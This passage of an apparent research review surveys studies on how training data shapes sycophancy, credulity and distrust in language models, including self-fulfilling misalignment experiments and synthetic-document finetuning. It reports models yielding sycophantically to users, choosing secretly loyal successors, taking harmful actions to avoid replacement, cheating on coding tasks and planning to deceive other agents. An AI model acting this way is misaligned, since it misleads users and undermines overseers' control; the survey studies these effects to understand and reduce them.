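Three of the four rises after preference training were in Olmo 3, one on each benchmark. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced a much larger rise in the same model to how its developers produced the preference data. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". Olmo 3 7B abandoned 12% of its answers after supervised finetuning and 32% after preference training.

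For about half of the preference data, the developers took every preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected answer from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives way under pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues repeated preference training on this half alone and got a model that gave way 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

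Yet the data contain no visible sycophancy. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples are multi-turn conversations. A user corrects a fact in 11 of them, and none shows a model giving in to a mistaken user. Removing up to 60,000 examples selected by an attribution method did little to reduce sycophancy. Training a model only to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half the increase in sycophancy, so the contrast between the teachers also matters.

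Blank and colleagues changed the data and trained again, which gives stronger causal evidence than comparing released checkpoints. The dispute tends to merge the claim that preference training causes sycophancy with the claim that people expressed a preference for it, but the first can be true without the second. Because the influence was spread across examples that look neutral, scoring them one by one for sycophancy could miss the cause. This limits what the dataset scores in *Don't Blame The Preferences* can show.

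### Yielding during pretraining

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints for sycophancy, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each a path from early pretraining to a released model.

Early checkpoints know less than later ones, so they would start from different answers. To prevent this, Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves. Each item begins with a short moral account, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The conversation already contains a verdict from the assistant, "wrong" in one version and "acceptable" in the other. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Their measure is:

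capitulation = probability of dropping the verdict after disagreement − probability of dropping it after the neutral remark

The subtraction matters because at the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Without it, this instability would look like sycophancy.

In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction-like data entered the mix. Capitulation to a bare challenge, such as "Are you sure?", rose 2,000 steps later. In Apertus, capitulation to an opinion showed no lasting increase during pretraining, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at supervised finetuning. K2-Horizon, another open model, already capitulated to opinions at its first published checkpoint. Across 29 lineages, post-training typically changed capitulation by 0.11, increasing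 it in some and decreasing it in others.

The timing of the rise in Olmo 3 suggests that the instruction data may be the cause, but midtraining also brought more code and mathematics. Apertus trained on some instruction-style text during pretraining without a similar rise, so the presence of such text isn't enough to explain it. Huang and Cai say they can locate a change but not isolate its cause. In Olmo 3, the effect of the user's opinion stayed about the same when it came in the same message as the question, with no earlier answer to defend. But the model became more likely to give way in a conversation, and it may have learned this from how conversations between users and assistants usually go.

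Simpler forms of suggestibility seem to appear much earlier. *Learning to be fooled* (2026) followed Olmo 2 through 25 pretraining checkpoints. According to Huang and Cai's summary, a suggested answer began to sway the model within a few billion tokens. The effect of leading questions on particular items also remained after the researchers controlled for the model's scores with neutral wording.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about a model's own inner states. In an untrained Olmo model, the rate of denials differed by 0.4 percentage points across five ways of framing the question. From the first billion tokens onwards, the difference stayed between 31.6 and 50.4 points, and it was 43.2 after four trillion tokens. The initial rise is unsurprising, since an untrained model hardly responds to wording. The lasting sensitivity is more informative, because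 it didn't fade as the model learned more.

### Why studies disagree about base models

Yao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about bare challenges. They let a model answer a multiple-choice question itself and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral dropped at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of certainty, except where Qwen2.5 was least sure. Every post-trained version dropped more than its base did at the same level of certainty. The released models dropped more than half of their correct answers on the questions where they were least sure.

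Yao and colleagues compared models at equal certainty because how often a model changes its answer depends on two quantities. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is how much the user's suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.50 and the suggested answer 0.25. Its own answer leads by ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.69, so a suggestion that reduces the lead by 1 changes the answer. If a finetuned model gives the two answers 0.90 and 0.02, the lead is 3.8, and a suggestion that reduces it by 2 leaves the answer unchanged. The finetuned model looks more resistant even though the suggestion moved it twice as far. In the models that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training multiplied the typical lead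 by between 2 and 20, which can hide how strongly a suggestion still affects them.

The position of a suggestion also affects how often models give way to it. Post-trained models switched to a wrong option on 12–52% of the questions they knew when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and on 61–100% when the same sentence came as a reply to their answer. A model can therefore mostly resist its user on one benchmark and nearly always give way on another.

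Two papers with the same lead author show how much the prompt format can matter. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave base models the same chat-formatted prompts as the finished assistants, and reported in July that four of five base models almost never changed a correct answer to match a misleading hint. Llama 3.1's base model did so 11 times, and the finished assistant about 5,950 times. The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model changed its answers more often than its assistant did. This may be partly because its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, but nobody has tested this.

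*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that four of six base models rarely answered correctly in a chat format, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. In plain text, base models often followed the hints, and tuning significantly reduced this in four of the six families.

The researchers then finetuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading hints. In chat format, this raised its rate of following hints to at least that of Tülu 3's finetuned checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples. Finetuning on 200 examples of code also brought it to about that rate. The same small set of attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, accounted for much of the effect. A study comparing checkpoints would therefore find that the behaviour first appears in chat after supervised finetuning, even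 though the finetuning data need not contain any sycophancy. Most likely, pretraining gives the model the tendency to follow hints, and finetuning extends it to conversations.

Differences between tests therefore account for much of the disagreement about base models. Base models may score high on SycEval for reasons other than sycophancy. SycEval doesn't use a neutral remark as a control, so it counts answers that an unstable model would have changed anyway. Its later rebuttals also contain justifications and citations, and a model that yields to those may be credulous rather than sycophantic.

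Huang and Cai did include a neutral remark and still found that most base models yield, even to bare challenges, so this part of the disagreement remains. A model may be less likely to abandon its own answer than a verdict someone else wrote for it, and moral verdicts may be easier to change than factual answers. The models also differ. Olmo 3 became much more likely to yield during midtraining, and it isn't one of the base models Yao and colleagues tested. Giving both tests to the same base models would show which explanation is right.

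The disputed results on preference training agree better when compared model by model. For Tülu 3, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Blank and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues all found that models gave way to pushback less often after preference training. For Olmo 3, both studies that measured this step found an increase, of 3.3 points with SycEval's rebuttals and 20 points with short challenges. Blank and colleagues also made Tülu 3 more than twice as sycophantic by repeating its preference training with Olmo 3's method, which pairs a large and a small teacher. Preference training can therefore cause sycophancy, but it isn't the general cause. Whether it increases or reduces sycophancy seems to depend mainly on the training recipe, and the test affects the size of the change.

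Reinforcement learning after preference training may contribute more to sycophancy than is usually assumed. Gupta and colleagues found in October that this stage strengthened the effect of misleading hints in 12 of 13 comparisons across Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, and the late rise in Olmo 3's Perez score is consistent with that result. However, Blank and colleagues saw little change at this stage in how Olmo 3 responds to pushback.

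### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Two models can each give way on 30 questions out of 100 without sharing a single one of them. Huang and Cai therefore measured which questions a model yields on separately from how much it yields overall. They tried to predict a released model's pattern across 240 items from an earlier checkpoint. Some items are easy to dislodge without any pressure, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers. They then added its responses to pressure and calculated:

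added information = 1 − (error with the responses to pressure) / (error without them)

A value of 0 means the earlier checkpoint's responses to pressure do not improve the prediction, and 1 means they make it perfect. The median for base models was 0.03, even though many of them already yielded a great deal. Preference-stage checkpoints of the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models reached 0.78 to 0.97. For the released Tülu 3 8B, its own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while another model trained from the same Llama base removed 19%.

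For example, disagreement made Hermes 3, one assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, much more likely to drop its verdict on the story about the peanut cookies. The chance rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, built on the same base, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

Pretraining and midtraining data may thus largely determine how readily a model yields, while post-training data may determine where it yields, so a search for the documents behind sycophancy may have a different answer for each. In models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, the base was a much better predictor of where the final model yielded, with values from 0.33 to 0.94. This suggests that supervised finetuning and preference training cause most of the change in where a model yields.

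Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the contributions of pretraining and finetuning by swapping instruction datasets between models, a method they call cross-tuning. They finetuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on each model's instruction dataset, using three seeds for every combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, including anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable). The models' bias scores should be similar among those with the same instruction data if that data causes the biases, or among those with the same pretrained base if pretraining does.

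The models' profiles grouped better by base model than by instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. The order was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had finetuned. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data here, but a score of 0.104 still means considerable overlap, so pretraining didn't fully determine the profiles. The experiment included no preference training and didn't measure sycophancy.

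These findings are compatible with those of Huang and Cai. Models with different bases can have different average biases even if models with the same base give in on different questions. But cross-tuning can't show that the corpus caused the difference between the bases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora and then finetuning each version identically, but decided it would cost too much.

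## Removing or adding documents and pretraining again

Data ablation gives the strongest evidence that particular documents caused a model's habit, but it is so expensive that most published experiments use models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The experiment that comes closest to testing a disposition varied text about AI, not text about evidence or trust.

### How to run an ablation

Suppose a researcher suspects that conspiracist writing made the imaginary model distrustful. The researcher first has to define which documents to remove. Removing every document that states a conspiracy theory would also remove debunkings. The researcher could instead remove only documents that endorse one, but couldn't identify those with a list of keywords.

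Any filter will miss some target documents and flag others by mistake. Say the corpus has 1 million documents, 20,000 of which endorse a conspiracy theory, and the filter flags 72,000 documents, 18,000 of them real targets. Its recall, the share of targets that it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are targets, is 25%. The 2,000 targets it misses (false negatives) may be enough to make the new model distrustful. The filter also removes 54,000 documents by mistake (false positives), so if the new model is less distrustful, that may be because it trained on fewer spy novels or fewer reports of real scandals.

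Even a perfect filter would remove knowledge along with the attitude. A conspiracist article about a bank failure also names the bank, the regulator and the date, and a model that never trained on it may express less doubt about the regulator only because it has learned less about the regulator. Researchers could test for this by training a third model on the original data minus an equal amount of even-tempered text on the same subjects. If it changed as much as the filtered model, the attitude of the deleted text was probably not the cause.

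The researcher then has to replace the deleted documents so that all the models train on the same number of tokens. Drawing again from the remaining documents is simple, but it shifts the corpus towards other subjects. Using other documents on the same subject keeps the mix steadier. The models should also have the same architecture and, as far as possible, train on the documents in the same order. The tests should cover the habit itself and any skills or subject knowledge that the deletion might have damaged.

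### A filter for dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind in full. The filter was meant to keep a model from learning expert biology that might help someone make a biological weapon, so it targeted knowledge rather than a disposition. The researchers measured this knowledge with a public test of related but harmless facts.

Their filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks, which settled about 91% of cases with very little computation. In the second stage, a small classifier, finetuned on 198,184 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to belong to the target. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

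O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, 50 billion of them in midtraining. For one filtered model, they used only the keyword list, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. For another, they also applied the classifier to the midtraining data, and the share removed there fell to 4.96%. The classifier cleared nearly half of the midtraining documents that the keywords had caught, which gives a rough idea of how many false positives the list produces on its own. They used some of the cleared documents to replace removed ones, to keep the proportion of scientific text about the same.

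The test offers four answers to each question, and always choosing the longest one scores 46%, so a model can beat chance without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a version that scores the text of each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Training them on 305 million tokens of the target text largely failed to restore the knowledge.

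O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. The models could still use the facts that the filter had removed from their training data. The same might be true of a habit of doubt. A model that never trained on conspiracist writing might still adopt its reasoning from an article that a user pastes in. An ablation should therefore test the models with and without such an article.

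O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target documents with errors and mixed the results into midtraining. They expected this to reduce the model's knowledge of the target even further, but it often increased it. They suspect that the rewritten text still taught the model enough biology to exploit weaknesses in the test, and that thousands of unconnected errors don't produce a coherent false belief.

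O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well on behaviour as on knowledge. Two other groups had removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so deleting those documents removes it, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on credulity or suspicion. If it's right, filtering would be a poor way to reduce either.

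### Deleting words instead of documents

Much of the collateral loss comes from discarding whole documents to remove a few passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology. Their classifier marks individual tokens. The training program then ignores the model's predictions on the marked tokens, and in one version it also replaces the tokens with a placeholder so that the model never sees them.

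The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on educational web pages. At 521 million parameters, token filtering could harm predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, while harming predictions of biology papers less. This advantage grew with model size. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match a model filtered with the placeholder method on medical text, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

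Models can learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Occasional distrustful remarks in otherwise neutral articles might similarly teach a model distrust, and a filter that keeps or removes whole documents would leave those remarks in.

Distrust is harder to label in text than medical content. In "The ministry denied it again", the word "again" may express distrust, but it could also appear in a neutral chronology. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, whereas earlier work on toxicity had found that filtering makes refusals harder to teach. This contrast fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and behaviour.

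### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether a language model tends to behave like the AIs described in its pretraining data. That data is full of films, essays and research papers in which AIs deceive people or seize power. A model that has learned to predict how AIs behave might therefore behave the same way when developers tell it that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means pursuing goals that conflict with what the developers intended.

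The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts and 1,503 from a textbook. For each question from the articles and podcasts, they generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents were written as news stories, lectures, research papers and film summaries. They generated none for the textbook questions, so those questions show whether an effect carries over to new scenarios.

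They also built a keyword filter for natural text about AI. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "transformer", were enough to remove a document on their own, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". They aimed to catch all 230 hand-labelled examples of hostile machines while removing less than 10% of the corpus, and the final list flagged 9.30% of pretraining documents and 7.88% of midtraining documents. Because the filter heavily favoured recall, it removed much neutral text about AI along with the stories about hostile machines. Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers, and "transformer" presumably caught some pages about electrical equipment.

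The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. "Throughout" means that the documents Tice and colleagues added made up about 1% of the tokens in pretraining and midtraining. "At the end" means that they trained the finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them from the added documents. The post-trained models answered without a system prompt, which is an instruction that a developer can place before a conversation.

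| Text about AI | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Negative documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Negative documents at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Positive documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
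| Positive documents at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

Adding positive documents throughout training cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 9%, while filtering cut them only to 31%. The effect of the positive documents carried over to the textbook questions. Adding negative documents throughout training raised the rate only to 51% on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook questions. Combining filtering with positive documents cut the base model's rate to 4%, but the advantage over positive documents alone mostly disappeared after post-training.

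Comparing the positive and negative models largely avoids the problem of lost knowledge. Both sets of documents describe AIs in the same kinds of situation and differ mainly in what the AI does, so the gap between 9% and 51% can't come from one model knowing more about the subject. The effect of filtering is harder to interpret, because the filter removed information about the subject as well as the attitude expressed in the documents.

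### Weighing the result

Each question has two options, so a model that guesses scores 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% shows only a weak preference for the aligned action, and the 51% after adding negative documents looks like no preference. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders. They found that this bias was largest in the unfiltered model, so part of the gap between 45% and 31% may reflect how the models handle lettered options. The 74% for negative documents at the end is much clearer, since neither guessing nor a bias towards one letter would produce it.

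The positive documents also resemble the test. Many describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it, which is close to a worked answer. The textbook questions reduce this worry but don't remove it, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about the same field. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents written with the test in mind. They suggest that stories are mostly plot and scenery, or that a model of this size doesn't apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes choices.

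The effect also appears narrow on personality questionnaires. Scores on the five standard traits, such as agreeableness, barely differed between the models. The positive documents lowered the base model's scores on psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of the differences.

Each condition had only one training run, so the published error bars show how much the answers varied across the eight question formats, but not across seeds. A 36-point gap is very unlikely to be seed noise, but a 4-point gap might be. The models with added documents also trained on the corpus in a different order, so the models weren't perfectly matched.

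After post-training, the filtered model's advantage on the article questions shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the system prompt. The model with negative documents throughout had the highest rate of these four base models, but after post-training its rate was lower than both the unfiltered and the filtered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, negative documents at the end left the rate above the unfiltered model's even after post-training. The same kind of text therefore raised or lowered the final rate depending on when it appeared in training, and nobody has a tested explanation for this.

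Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates stayed near their post-training levels instead of drifting back towards those of the base models. But after finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports, all four main models began giving misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, and no pretraining corpus consistently protected against this.

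On seven tests of general ability, the average score was 49% for the unfiltered model, 48% for the filtered one and 45% for the one given positive documents throughout. Tice and colleagues worry more that filtering leaves a model with a poorer understanding of AI, which those tests would not detect. On the personality questions, the filtered model answered closer to chance, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. They also think it is likely to lack knowledge of how an AI's actions could be harmful. Such a model would give poor advice on the risks of AI, even if it made fewer bad choices on a test.

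The parallel with credulity is weak in one respect, because documents about AI describe the character the model plays. A statement like "an AI in this position refuses" bears directly on what the model should do next. Most conspiracist writing is about governments, banks and laboratories, so a model would have to learn how the writer reasons and then reason that way itself when acting as an assistant. Some of the experiment's questions concern sycophancy, but the published rates pool all topics, and the experiment was not designed to measure credulity or suspicion of users.

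### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to reproduce the effect under conditions closer to commercial training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents, another on 230,000 of the negative ones, and a third on neither. They then post-trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden a difference.

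On the two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversation, the positive and negative models mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model with no extra documents. The negative model did better than the positive one on one benchmark that tests concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

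OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more efficiently later. That would also fit the odd result for negative documents throughout training. The experiment doesn't refute the earlier finding, because it added the documents only after pretraining and 340 million tokens may have been too few. But it shows that a large effect on questions resembling the documents can disappear in ordinary use, so an ablation for credulity would need tests in which the model reads a long file or carries out a task, as well as questions with two answers.

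Documents added at this stage can also have effects that appear only after later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on different documents about an assistant's values. In one set, the assistant likes certain cheeses because they are affordable, and in the other because they are American. They then finetuned both copies on the same conversations, which express those cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The pattern held on average over four seeds.

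They used the same method on AI agents that discover they may be replaced and could prevent it by doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% when it was trained on documents explaining the intended principles and then finetuned on examples of good conduct. Neither step alone reduced the rate nearly as much. This may explain part of the disagreement with OpenAI, which deliberately left out that kind of finetuning.

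These experiments didn't involve pretraining from scratch, but they are relevant to designing experiments that do. Two corpora might produce base models that look equally credulous, and the same post-training might then make one much more credulous than the other. A researcher who tested only the base models would miss this difference.

### Large models tolerate poor text

Results on general ability seem to suggest that developers needn't remove bad text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a raw sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The raw sample had 670 million tokens, and the filters kept between 2% and 50% of them. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, until further training stopped helping. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters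 or more did better on the raw sample, given enough training.

They then added junk text to the pretraining data. Random strings of letters did little harm to the larger models. Web pages with their words shuffled helped, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still occur together in a scrambled sentence. Given enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with the normal text plus twice as much shuffled text than with the normal text alone.

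Raw text outperforms filtered text only with a great deal of computation. For a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that training on the unfiltered text would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to beat training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, one of the filters they tested. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, so developers still have reason to filter for quality.

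The experiments mainly measure how well a model predicts three collections of cleaner text. A model can improve on that measure by learning to predict hoaxes and encyclopaedias separately, as long as it can distinguish them. A disposition, however, concerns what the model does when the prompt doesn't show which kind of text to predict. In the paper, for example, the model trained with added shuffled text lost its advantage on the first word of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the words will be in order. A base model given a question about a ministry with no other context is in a similar position, since either a reporter or a conspiracist might be answering.

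Mohri and colleagues offer a mathematical model as an explanation, and it depends on the same condition. It assumes that good and bad text are separate tasks whose inputs don't overlap, in which case a model with enough capacity can learn every task without interference. A conspiracist account and an official account of the same bank failure break that assumption because they give opposite answers to one question.

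Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, but they argue that such false text is rare. In a small check, they searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions and had a language model judge whether each document supported the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. But conspiracist writing isn't concentrated on the topics of astronomy or genetics exams, and an article can be distrustful without contradicting any exam answer. The experiments also didn't include post-training or measure attitude.

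Poor text can do more damage when a model trains on it last. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained four finished models further on Twitter posts, using about 1.2 million tokens in the main comparison, and then repeated some instruction training. They tested two definitions of junk, one covering short, very popular posts and the other covering superficial content, including conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait. Each junk set had a control set of the same size, made up of long, unpopular posts for the first definition and better-quality posts for the second. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B got 57.2% right after training on the short, popular posts and 72.1% after training on the long, unpopular ones.

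On a questionnaire for psychopathy, Llama scored 2.2 out of 100 before the experiment and 46.1 after training on the junk set that included conspiracy theories. Training on the better-quality posts, which served as the control, also raised the score, to 25.8, so the junk can't be blamed for the whole rise. The score didn't change steadily with the share of junk in the mixture. With 80% junk it was 9.3, lower than in the control. Xing and colleagues didn't test whether any of the models had become more conspiratorial.

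## How text about people can make a model suspicious or self-doubting

In October 2026, two research groups tested whether text about people can change how much a model trusts others or itself. Both finetuned models that had already been trained, so their results show how certain text can affect a model but don't establish where an existing model's habits came from.

### Four versions of the same document

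*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) studies whether descriptions of people who use AI chatbots change how a model treats people. It defines a model's social prior as its general expectations about its users' intentions. Usage reports, news stories and accounts of fraud describe chatbot users, and much of this text will probably end up in future models' training data.

The researchers used synthetic-document finetuning. In this method, researchers write a description of a world in which some claim is true. A language model then writes thousands of documents set in that world, and a second model trains on them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. This experiment used four versions of a claim about the main reason people use AI assistants: to help others, to pursue their own legitimate goals, to get a task done, or to gain an advantage over others by deceit, coercion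 or breaking rules.

Kumar and colleagues compiled 1,625 combinations of field, role and task from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. To keep everything but the person's purpose equal, they had the language model write one outline for each set of documents, with the purpose left blank, and then four documents that filled the blank differently. The four had the same genre, names and dates, and were about the same length. In one set of newspaper articles, a product manager uses an assistant to draft a product strategy. She wants to make the product accessible to people with severe motor impairments in the prosocial version, and to deceive executives into approving a bigger budget in the antisocial version.

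Each corpus had 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each corpus, each with a different seed. Because the corpora match in subject and genre, a difference between the prosocial and antisocial models must come from the motive or from something that accompanies it, such as a harsher tone.

### Bad intent in ordinary requests

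The antisocial model learned the claim, endorsing 98% of statements that users mainly exploit others, compared with 7% for the original model. The models' estimates of users' motives still differed after a system message warned the models that they had been finetuned on something false.

The change spread beyond AI users. On a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, the antisocial model's trust in AI users fell from 3.67 to 1.00, and its trust in people generally fell from 4.00 to 1.67. It also described the world as less good and less safe. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found a similar pattern after finetuning on liberal and conservative conversations. The shifts were smaller on questions further from the training topics, but still affected other tasks.

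The most direct test of suspicion used requests written in three versions, one harmless, one malicious and one that could serve either purpose. When given no information about the user, the antisocial model read negative intent into 78% of the harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for any other model. It did the same for 99% of the ambiguous requests, compared with at most 23% for the others. Every model, including the original, recognised at least 87% of the malicious requests, so the antisocial training mainly added false alarms.

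Kumar and colleagues then placed five earlier requests from the same fictional user before each new one. In the prosocial history, a college instructor asks for a lesson outline that suits students at different levels, while in the exploitative history, the instructor wants an outline that gives one class an edge over its neighbours. On ambiguous requests, the exploitative history made the other three finetuned models 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to infer bad intent than the prosocial history did. The antisocial model showed no difference between the two. It already inferred bad intent 99% of the time, which left little room for the exploitative history to raise its suspicion, but the prosocial history didn't lower it either.

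Suspicion didn't make the model more careful. On a scale from 0 (refusing) to 1 (helping directly), its score rose from 0.03 to 0.27 on malicious requests and fell from 0.87 to 0.79 on harmless ones, compared with the original model. It also chose psychopathic answers on 96% of the items in a personality test, up from 2%. The model may have adopted the motives that the documents attribute to people, as well as learning to expect them in others.

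A simulated fishery produced similar results. Five agents share a lake where the remaining fish double every month, up to a limit. In 15 runs, the antisocial model replaced one of five original models. It privately planned to mislead the others in its first month in every run, and no group lasted the full 12 months. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted all 12 months.

The antisocial model was also the least sycophantic on the ELEPHANT scales when giving advice, so a developer who measured only sycophancy would have recorded an improvement. But before answering, it described the user in terms of manipulation, deception or advantage over others in 36% of cases, against at most 8% for the other models.

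### The trust game

In the trust game, the model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. If the model sends $4, the other player receives $12. If that player returns $5, the model ends with $11 and the other player with $7. Sending money pays off only if the other player returns more than a third of what arrives.

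Kumar and colleagues gave the antisocial model a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had returned very little. The model sent that player $0.08 on average. It sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. In both cases, the other player kept whatever wasn't returned. A model that had only become less willing to part with money would have sent little in both cases, so the $0.08 seems to reflect distrust of people.

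The high figure for the device is harder to explain, because a device that returns very little is also a bad investment. The original model sent similar amounts to the person ($3.93) and the device ($3.64). Finetuning lowered the amount for the person by $3.85 and raised the amount for the device by $3.55. Distrust of people explains only the first change.

The model's distrust was strongest towards the group that the documents described. When the record showed generous returns, the antisocial model sent $7.26 to a person but $3.66 to an AI user, while the prosocial model sent about $8.60 to each. Yet the two models expected nearly the same return from the AI user, about $15 on a transfer of $10, so a lower expectation can't explain the antisocial model's lower transfer.

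Stated beliefs also didn't match actions when there was no record. The antisocial model's questionnaire score for trust had fallen sharply, and it predicted that a transfer of $10 would return $9.73, a small loss, while the original model predicted $11.30. Yet the antisocial model sent a stranger $3.47, more than twice the original model's $1.54.

The prosocial model sent strangers even more, so finetuning on documents of either kind seems to have raised transfers. That makes it the better comparison for the antisocial model. But it also behaved oddly, sending nothing after three exploitative exchanges and $4.30 after ten. Seven more bad exchanges are no reason for greater trust, so the amounts are evidently a noisy measure of it.

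### Which part of the text mattered

Finetuning only on documents that make the same claim may exaggerate their effect, so Kumar and colleagues also mixed such documents with web text. When antisocial documents made up 1% of the tokens, the model endorsed 64.4% of the claims about exploitative users, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. Random answers would have scored about 42%, because the questions had two or four options. The model trained on web text therefore mostly rejected these claims, and adding about 130 antisocial documents, each repeated about three times, was enough to make the model endorse most of them.

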